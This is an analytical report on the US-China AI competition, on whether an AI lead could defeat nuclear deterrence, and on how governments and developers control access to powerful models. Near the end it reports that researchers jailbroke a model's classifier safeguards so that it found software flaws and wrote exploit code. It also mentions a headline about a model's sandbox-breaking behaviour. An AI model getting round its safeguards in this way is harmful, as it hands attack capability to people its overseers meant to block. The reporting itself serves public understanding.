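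Anthropic argues that action against both distillation and evasion of the export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that ending distillation alone would bring the gap to 13 months, near the low end of that range. Anthropic's estimate deserves some caution because the company would profit from weaker Chinese competitors. The estimate also assumes determined enforcement. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December, Rhodium Group considers it more likely that the United States will settle between strict enforcement and giving up the controls in a deal with China.

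### How much each economy uses AI

A large gap in test scores can also make very little difference to a customer. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven models to build an online coffee shop. Most produced a site that worked perfectly, but El Financiero reports that the job cost $48.99 with Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. OpenAI's cheapest model cost $4.35, so Chinese models are not the only cheap ones. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem.

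China's AI Plus plan of August 2025 sets ambitious targets for AI use. It aims for AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. People who have an AI assistant on their phone but never use it might count towards these targets. Qian warns that American commentators often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

Estimates of actual use conflict on which country is ahead. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 28% of working-age Americans used generative AI, compared with about 16% of working-age people in China. But China's official internet agency had counted 515 million users by June 2025, more than a third of the population. Microsoft relies partly on data from its own software, which may miss people who use Chinese apps. The Chinese government has an interest in reporting a high number.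 Neither source measures how much work people do with AI.

Revenue is also an imperfect guide to how much AI is being used. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. If they charged a quarter as much for the same work, as Moonshot did for the coffee shop, they would be doing 40% as much work. That figure would still leave out work done by people who download a Chinese model and run it without paying its developer.

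JPMorganChase concludes that the US and Chinese governments are making different bets on AI. The United States is investing in the most advanced chips and models, and expects the best AI to bring a lasting strategic advantage. China is betting on wide use at home, cheap models that are good enough for most jobs, and exports of whole AI systems to developing countries. China's approach fits Ding's argument that a country's rise depends on how widely it uses a technology. The bank thinks the United States is still ahead overall, but that China is gaining in the areas where its progress would be hardest to reverse.

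A shortage of chips may have helped push China toward cheap models. But China would still need a great many chips to run them throughout its economy, and the same analysts acknowledge that running leading models may take even more computing power than training them. Export controls could therefore hurt China's strategy of wide use as much as its attempts to match the best American models.

If both bets partly succeeded, neither country would gain a decisive advantage. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, forecasts this kind of uneven two-power order in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Myth of the AI Race*. The United States might keep the best models and most of the chips while China put AI into more factories and sold it to more of the world. Customers in other countries would benefit because each power would have a reason to undercut the other's prices.

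### What other countries can obtain

A country without a leading AI developer can pay to use American models over the internet as long as the companies and the US government allow it. It can also download a Chinese model that is perhaps four to eight months behind the best and keep using it even if relations with China break down. Running the model is harder than downloading it, because Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Smaller open models need less equipment but are noticeably weaker.

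Such countries have very little data-centre capacity of their own. The United States has nearly 160 watts per person, China about 23, India about 2.5 and the whole of Africa about one. Many governments will therefore have to rent computing power from abroad or invite foreign companies to build data centres. This does not always tie them to one side. Bresnick (2026) observes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a way to spread. The November rule makes advanced AI chips harder to get by requiring exporters to have a licence to ship them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

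### Unreleased models and a sudden acceleration

All these estimates of the gap in months compare released models. If American companies used their best models privately for three months before releasing them, and Chinese companies released theirs at once, a measured gap of six months would mean a real gap of nine. If only Chinese companies held models back, the real gap would be smaller than the measured one.

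A sudden acceleration in American research would also take a long time to appear in these estimates. Suppose China is six months behind and American progress becomes three times as fast, while the pace of China's doesn't change. The measured gap would stay at six months for the next six months, because new Chinese models would still be matching American ones from before the acceleration. After a year, the best Chinese model would match what the Americans had two months into the acceleration, so the gap would be ten months. But the difference in ability would triple within the first six months.

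Even if Amodei is right that AI progress has sped up since the summer, and China has not kept pace, estimates of how many months China is behind would barely change before early 2027. By then, the rule on rented chips may also be slowing Chinese developers, so a wider gap would have two possible causes. ByteDance and Tencent reportedly have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, so the rule would probably slow them less. If they fell behind as quickly as Moonshot, faster American research would be the more likely cause.

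## Whether an AI lead could defeat a nuclear-armed rival

If the United States extended its lead in AI from months to years, China would still have hundreds of nuclear missiles. Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean an advantage that would let a state dominate the whole world. To have one, the leader would need a way to stop its rivals from destroying its cities in retaliation.

Second-strike capability is the ability to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate with a devastating one. As long as two rivals both have it, striking first would be suicidal for either. It is the hardest obstacle for a state with an AI lead to overcome, because a rival can keep it while falling far behind in almost everything else.

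Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to end mutual deterrence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy gave the example of North Korea. The combined economic output of the United States and South Korea is about 1,000 times North Korea's, which is ten times the gap that Sytsma looked for in RAND's simulations. Yet they can rarely make North Korea do anything it strongly opposes. Its nuclear weapons explain only part of this, since it had Chinese protection and artillery within range of Seoul long before its first nuclear test.

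A state with an AI lead could try to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival launched them, block the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming a great power has so far been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s.

### Finding submarines

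Missile submarines are usually the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. The oceans are getting noisier and submarines quieter. Nuclear submarines have collided because neither crew detected the other. AI might help find submarines by combining faint signs that human analysts would miss in data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites.

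An AI-enabled first strike would have to work extremely well to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. If the rival has twelve submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all twelve is about 54% (0.95^12). That leaves a 46% chance that at least one survives, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

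| Chance of destroying each submarine | All twelve destroyed | At least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 72% |
| 95% | 54% | 46% |
| 99% | 89% | 11% |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 1.2% |

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each submarine at sea would have a 54% chance of destroying all twelve. To have a 95% chance of destroying all twelve, it would need a 99.6% chance against each. If only eight were at sea, the 54% would rise to 66%. All of Britain's nuclear weapons are on its four submarines, and only one is normally on patrol, so an attacker that could easily hit the others in port would have a 95% chance of disarming Britain.

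A breakthrough in sensing would undermine the assumption of independence, because a method that revealed one submarine would probably reveal the others too. In the extreme case, a new sensor has a 95% chance of revealing all twelve and a 5% chance of revealing none. The average number of surviving submarines stays at 0.6, but the attacker's chance of destroying the whole fleet rises from 54% to 95%. The other 5% of the time, the attacker starts a nuclear war against an intact fleet. A countermeasure that defeated the sensor would likewise protect every submarine at once.

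In *AI and International Security*, published by OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine such a breakthrough coming quickly. In their scenario, AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast by 2030, so by 2040 the technology reaches the level otherwise expected in about 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went to sea, sensing would be 50 years ahead of the level otherwise expected when the submarines retire.

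This example only illustrates what might be possible. The paper mentions research on superconductors that could make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical, but says nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Even if AI sped up the science, the attacker would still have to manufacture the sensors, test them and spread them over tens of millions of square miles of ocean, including places where the rival could destroy them.

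The defender's hardware is also slow to build and change. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. The paper suggests that the United States prepare many different ways to retaliate, so that one breakthrough could not defeat them all, but it acknowledges that this could start an arms race. Jason Pruet worked on both papers, so the papers' agreement about the danger is not independent confirmation.

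Winter-Levy expects defenders to respond more cheaply. They could jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where their own navies can protect them. Winter-Levy also cites a study by Tom Stefanick, which concludes that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. But in OpenAI's scenario, 20 years of progress in sensing would take two. The two forecasts differ mostly on how much AI will speed up science.

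The Cold War shows that a navy's submarines can lose some of their protection from attack for a while. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, but never good enough to destroy them all at once. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic.

### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these trucks, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. An attacker that didn't know exactly where a truck was could fire several nuclear warheads into the area where it might be, so AI that shrank this area would reduce the number of warheads needed.

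If the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 37%. If the attacker must also destroy the twelve submarines from the earlier example, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 20%. These figures again assume that the outcomes are independent. They also leave out missiles in underground silos, whose locations are known but which require a very accurate hit.

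Lalwani points out that the defender could hide its launchers without advanced AI. It could cover roads with netting, move trucks under cloud cover and build dummy launchers. With four dummies for every real launcher, the attacker would have to follow 500 vehicles instead of 100. During a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites used to find its launchers, although this might start the war it was trying to prevent.

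### Stopping the missiles in flight

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. Suppose one submarine survives and fires 100 warheads, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target.

| Interceptors per warhead | Warheads that get through, on average | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Almost zero |
| 2 | 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 90% |

The defender would need 300 interceptors to fire three at each warhead, and 3,000 if the submarine also released nine convincing decoys per warhead. Adding interceptors would also help less than the table suggests, because a decoy that fooled one interceptor would probably fool the others.

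AI could help missile defenses distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data about the decoys, which rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify. Missile defense would also be expensive. Winter-Levy says American officials are discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an attack as large as Russia could launch.

Pimpale thinks AI could reverse the cost advantage that attackers have over missile defenses. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would win this competition.

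That example needs interceptors to become 100 times cheaper, but Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. An interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as a missile. A leading state that needed three interceptors for every warhead, and more for the decoys, would still spend more than its rival.

Even the tenfold fall in costs would be difficult to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all this work for free, the companies' costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by about 70 to 80%. Pimpale expects components to become much cheaper, however. For example, a device that helps a satellite work out its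 orientation can cost over $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

Even perfect missile defence would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, and a state could try to smuggle a bomb into its rival's territory.

Strategists disagree about whether the leading state would need to stop every one of its rival's weapons. Most academic specialists think destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would achieve very little, because the remaining 10% would devastate the United States. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, a view known as damage limitation. If a first strike and missile defence together stopped 98% of 300 missiles, six would get through. A government might accept that risk if it already expected a nuclear attack, but it seems much less likely to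 do so in peacetime to gain power over a rival.

### Attacking command systems

Hacking the computers that control a rival's nuclear weapons would require no new factories or satellites. Winter-Levy considers it the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems. The danger is hard to assess because governments keep their weaknesses and methods of attack secret.

American nuclear command relies on more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command centres. Some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit. To disable a rival's command system with a cyberattack, attackers would need to stay undetected inside several different networks for a long time. They could not test their software on the real networks, because the rival might discover the test and think a nuclear attack had begun.

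Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander is to open if he or she concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain. The letter may contain orders to fire back. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch its missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders.

A cyberattack might therefore only delay the response. An hour's delay would help an attacker only if it could find the remaining submarines and launchers in that time. Delay might also help against launch on warning, a policy of firing missiles as soon as sensors detect an attack. Pimpale thinks AI-assisted hacking is unlikely to disable warning systems outright but could confuse them or make their operators less confident.

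### Overwhelming a rival's conventional forces

A leader might hope to win with non-nuclear weapons instead. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of warfare for RAND as four competitions:

- quantity against quality
- hiding against finding
- centralised against decentralised command
- cyber offence against cyber defence

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes a prediction that AI will favour quantity in war. In its example, 950 cheap drones face 300 fighter jets that are each nine times as lethal. The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, a simple model of battle from the First World War era, which measures a force's strength by multiplying the lethality of each aircraft by the square of the number of aircraft. The jets score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones score 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about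 300 left.

A small change in the number of drones reverses the result. With 850 instead of 950, the jets would win and about 100 of them would survive. The model also assumes that every aircraft can fire at every enemy, and it leaves out bases, fuel and range.

Large numbers of aircraft used to be expensive because each one needed a trained pilot. The study estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. If each of the 300 jets cost as much as a J-20, the 950 drones would cost about a third less than the jets they defeated. Cheaper aircraft help the state with more factories, which may not be the one with the best AI.

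According to the study, AI is less likely to succeed at finding a hidden enemy, because it should also help the enemy hide by coordinating decoys, fake radio traffic and movements that avoid satellites. Edward Geist, one of the seven researchers, had described such "fog of war machines" in War on the Rocks in 2019.

Part of the study's argument is that combining reports from many sensors into one accurate picture is an NP-hard problem, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This alone doesn't make hiding weapons safe, because approximate answers are often good enough. Companies plan good delivery routes every day, for example, even though finding the shortest route is also NP-hard. But an approximate answer is much less useful to a state that must destroy every one of its rival's nuclear weapons. The study's stronger point is that even superintelligent AI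 could not analyse information that nobody had collected.

The researchers expect armies to keep today's mixture of central and local command, in which senior officers set goals and local units decide how to achieve them, because headquarters and front-line units would still know different things, however capable their AI was. In cyber conflict, they think AI could eventually favour defenders by helping programmers write software with fewer flaws, although the defenders' AI systems would be new targets for attackers.

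Pruet and colleagues conclude that organisational change matters as much as technology, so the advantage might go to the side that manages the transition best. This agrees with the adoption-capacity theory described earlier. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told them that an army unable to absorb AI is like a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

The war in Ukraine supports parts of this. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, reports that average Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets about 15 to 20% of the time. When AI guides the last part of the flight, the rate rises above 80%, and pilots need only about 30 minutes of training. An army would then need little more than one drone per hit, instead of five to seven. The figures come from conversations with operators and companies, so they may be optimistic.

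This use of AI does not require a leading model. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's armed forces run small models on chips about a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Export controls on the best chips would do little to stop a rival from doing the same.

Victory in a conventional war would also leave the rival's nuclear weapons in place. The closer the leader came to destroying the rival's army or government, the more believable the rival's nuclear threats would become. NATO relied on such a threat during the Cold War, when it feared it could not stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with conventional forces.

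### How much time the rival would have

Whether these defences would work depends partly on how fast AI improves. If the leader gained new military abilities faster than the rival could respond, a disarming strike might be possible for a time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a jump from human-level to far superior AI within weeks or months could change their conclusion.

A rival would probably notice thousands of new interceptors or large numbers of sensors in the ocean, but it might not notice software that extracted more information from data its opponent already had. Such software could give the leading state an advantage quickly and in secret, but that state would have trouble trusting it. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. To act on this claim, which nobody could fully test, the president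 would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

Pimpale mentions that a rival that saw the danger coming could build more missiles, sabotage the leader's AI development or negotiate a treaty. Pruet and colleagues add that the rival has little reason to attack first if AI improves gradually, but much more if a sudden jump could leave it defenceless. Michael Horowitz told ChinaTalk that such an attack would make sense only if a state was almost certain that it could not catch up and that AGI would cancel out its nuclear weapons. A less certain state would be safer waiting than starting a war with a nuclear power.

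Preparing for a disarming strike could be dangerous even if AI never made one possible. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons in such a strike might let junior officers launch missiles, or decide to fire on the first warning. Both measures would make its deterrent harder to destroy, but they would also make an accidental war more likely.

American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* says that two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later. No state has attempted a disarming strike since 2006. This doesn't prove the scholars wrong, because a state could be able to carry out such a strike and choose not to.

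### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had something like a decisive military advantage from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It did not attack the Soviet Union or force it to give up its conquests. In that period, communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

Winter-Levy attributes American restraint partly to politics. Leaders did not want to start another war and thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack. But the United States was also weaker than its nuclear monopoly might suggest. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, bombers had to carry them to their targets, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response.

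The monopoly is therefore good evidence that a unique weapon does not automatically bring domination, but weaker evidence about what a state would do with AI that could disarm every opponent at little risk to itself. Pimpale argues that moral restraint might weaken too, because more accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, and a strike on nuclear forces might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That estimate assumes that the strike works and nobody fires back.

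### Venezuela and Iran

The American military used AI in major operations in 2026, but very little is public about how much difference it made. The Pentagon issued its "AI-first" strategy on 9 January, six days after American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The strategy therefore cannot explain the operation's success, although Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, presents the capture as a product of it. American forces may well have used AI in the operation anyway.

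In March, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) called the war in Iran America's first full-scale AI war and said that key details remained hidden. The public does not know which decisions the military automated or how well the systems performed. Measuring AI's contribution would require knowing how many targets it found that analysts would have missed, how many it misidentified and how much time it saved.

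Neither opponent had nuclear weapons, and the United States had far stronger armed forces than either before it adopted AI. The two operations show that the American military trusts AI enough to use it in combat. They provide little evidence about a war with China, which could jam communications and attack satellites. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the American military to assume that most future operations will have poor or no connectivity. AI that depends on distant data centres would be much less useful in those conditions.

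### The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks

There is more public evidence about cyberattacks. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used autonomous AI tools. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the tools searched the internet for exposed systems and quickly tried weak passwords, but did not exploit new vulnerabilities. CyberScoop reports that the NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

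The centre's annual review similarly found that none of the AI use it observed in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). Most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses, and even state-linked hackers often got in because nobody had installed an available update.

These findings count against the idea that AI already lets attackers break through every defence. But the attackers in the November report mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. A government with the best unreleased model could do more. The NCSC also cannot count attacks that nobody has detected. And AI has begun to find serious new flaws, including two in a programming language used by about 70% of websites.

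Well-defended organisations have been breached too. According to TechRadar's *We are too busy currently*, attackers using AI got into the CIA and other American intelligence agencies but did not reach the CIA's most critical information. Nuclear command networks are probably among a state's best-protected systems, so a break-in at an agency's less sensitive systems is weak evidence about whether a similar attack on those networks would work.

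Civilian infrastructure is more exposed. The NCSC expects AI cyberattacks on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Britain and the EU blame Russia for a failed attack on Poland's electricity grid in December 2025 that could have left 500,000 people without power. The state leading in AI could use such attacks to hurt a nuclear-armed rival badly without removing the rival's ability to retaliate.

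### Power over weaker states

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. An AI lead could give a great power a very large advantage over most states without them, because it could attack without first finding every nuclear-armed submarine or being able to intercept every missile. Cheaper drones, better intelligence and cyberattacks on power stations might be enough to win such a war quickly.

Winning would not guarantee political control. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but after years of fighting it failed to impose the governments it wanted. AI might make an occupation easier, for example through mass surveillance, but the occupier would still have to govern people who resisted it.

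Many states without nuclear weapons have an ally that has them. If China led in AI, the risk of war with the United States could still deter it from attacking Japan, provided Chinese leaders believed that America would put its own cities at risk for Japan. States that doubted an ally's protection would have a stronger reason to build their own nuclear weapons, and each one that succeeded would make it harder for any one state to dominate the world.

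Disarming every nuclear-armed rival is hard even when there are only two. If a state led both Russia and China in AI and had a 54% chance of disarming each, as in the submarine example, its chance of disarming both would be only about 29%. The chance might be even lower, because if the state attacked one first, the other would put its forces on alert.

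## Whether states would leave AI to the market or turn it into a weapon

A state that could not disarm a nuclear-armed rival might still use AI to spy on it, attack its power stations or overpower weaker neighbours. It might also let its companies sell the technology to the rival and those neighbours. Developers and governments will choose among these uses and several options in between.

### Five ways to give access to a powerful model

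A developer can sell its model to anyone, sell a version with safeguards that block dangerous requests, or offer the full model only to users it has approved. A government can allow sales only to allies, or keep the model for its own agencies.

| Policy | Who gains income | Who gains security | How easily rivals can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale | The developer earns most, and customers everywhere save money | Attackers and defenders get the same tool | Easily, by buying access and distilling the model |
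| Sale with safeguards | The developer earns almost as much | Most people gain, though safeguards also obstruct some defenders | Easily for ordinary abilities, less so for blocked ones |
| Approved users only | The developer earns much less | Approved organisations can repair their systems first | With difficulty, though each approved user is another target for thieves |
| Sale to allies only | The developer earns money only in allied markets | The alliance gains over its rivals | Through resellers, front companies or spies |
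| Exclusive state use | Nobody earns money from sales, and taxpayers cover the costs | One state gains, even over its allies | Only by stealing the model or building an equal one |

Exclusive use can also make the state that chooses it less safe. An intelligence agency that keeps a software flaw secret so that it can attack a rival's banks leaves its own country's banks vulnerable if they run the same software.

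### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic applied several of these policies to one family of models, and the American government briefly imposed a stricter one.

| Date | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Claude Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic admits about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5, and approved partners get Claude Mythos 5 |
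| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic cuts off everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its model Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to organisations such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, rather than selling it generally, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

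By June those partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking and repairing them was now the slow part. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, so the defenders' head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

Meanwhile, a private company, Anthropic, was choosing which organisations could search their own systems first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that OpenAI was vetting security researchers in a similar way. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those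 given access.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had safeguards in which smaller AI systems called classifiers checked users' requests. If the classifiers detected hacking, most kinds of biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable worked about as well as Mythos. The safeguards therefore had little effect on Anthropic's ordinary business, although they might have blocked most of what a security company wanted to do.

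Three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government acted because Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw.

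Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several of the older and weaker models Anthropic tested on the same tasks, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and could write the same code. If so, the order denied China only what it already had. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so its tests are not neutral evidence. The government also had some reason to worry about other jailbreaks, because Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a much broader one in a short test.

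In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. The directive had given no details of the security concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the American use of export controls.

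American organizations regained access to Mythos before Anthropic's foreign partners did. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, quote a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that allowed its release to "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. At the administration's request, OpenAI initially offered its new GPT-5.6 model only to partners that the government had approved.

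The government gained lasting influence from the episode without taking over any model. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on how it releases current and future models and to report any malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and computing power to test them.

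Access has since become wider and cheaper. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. Mythos Preview had cost $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8, a fall of 68% in seven months. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the classifiers also blocked about 55% fewer requests than those in the previous version.

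The same article gives a rough measure of how much ability Anthropic still withholds. In a test on 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, found 81.3% with its safeguards turned off. Most of the ability is already in a model that anyone can buy, but the safeguards keep customers from using it. A spy who stole the model's parameters could run it without those safeguards.

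### American claims on private AI

The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, wants fewer limits on how it can use commercial AI. Its January strategy was one of three memoranda that together set an "AI-first" agenda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy (Department of War, 2026) opens with a section titled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" and quotes a presidential order that gives both economic competitiveness and national security as reasons for the same policy.

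The strategy's most important instruction for developers is that the department must put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services (Defense One, 2026). A developer that accepts this wording lets the armed forces use its model for anything the law allows.

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Contract talks broke down, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Segal, who studies technology and security at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that American forces were using Claude in their operations in Iran at the time. To Segal, the Pentagon appeared to be trying to punish Anthropic and intimidate other companies.

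Anthropic and the Pentagon have each won a court ruling. In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain risk designation, made under a different rule.

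According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Washington majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks, though it did not doubt the company's good intentions. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The ruling does not stop the rest of the federal government from buying Claude or force Anthropic to build anything.

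Within four months, one department penalised Anthropic for restricting its model too much and another penalised it for restricting the model too little. Both times, the government claimed the final say over who could use the model and for what.

As long as several companies have good models, a single developer's refusal may not deprive the armed forces of much, because the Department of War needs only one company to accept its terms. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that in January the department was already planning to put Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, on its classified and unclassified networks.

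On 4 October President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the *Washington Examiner*. Choosing an intelligence chief to lead it suggests that the White House sees advanced AI partly as a security matter, though it does not show that the government plans to take the best models off the market.

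### China's claim on its developers

China's policy of "military-civil fusion" speeds the transfer of technologies with both civilian and military uses to its armed forces. Segal says Chinese companies and the state do not always want the same things, but the Communist Party is clearly in command. He considers this stable relationship one of China's advantages over the United States.

In April 2026, China also blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents with Chinese founders. *Why national security*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that market forces cannot explain this decision. Security is a plausible motive, but a government that wanted a strong commercial AI industry might also have blocked the sale. China sometimes gives up short-term gains for industrial reasons, as when it discourages Nvidia imports, which protects its own chipmakers.

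The Chinese Communist Party's control over AI developers has not reserved the technology for the state. Chinese developers still publish many of their best models, which gives foreigners more access than most American companies allow. The Chinese armed forces can use these models too, so the government does not have to choose between military use and wide commercial use.

### What it would cost to keep AI off the market

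Private money funds most AI development in the United States. According to Segal, private investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

If the government reserved Anthropic's models for itself, it would have to replace the company's revenue, which ran at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. The United States could afford this, since it is about 20 times the federal research figure but well under a tenth of the defence budget. Customers would lose more. In the earlier service example, the buyer saved nine times what the AI developer received (31.5 against 3.5). Customers could avoid most of this loss by switching to OpenAI or Google, unless the government took those companies' models as well.

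Banning only foreign sales would be cheaper for the government but could still damage a developer. Suppose a company earns 60 at home and 40 abroad. It spends 60 on research regardless of sales and 30% of its revenue on running its models for customers, which leaves a profit of 10. Without the foreign sales, its revenue falls to 60 and its costs to 78, so it loses 18. To break even, it would have to cut research by 30%, which could shrink the technological lead that the ban was supposed to protect.

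Banning sales to China alone would cost far less than also cutting off allies, because Anthropic and OpenAI already don't serve China.

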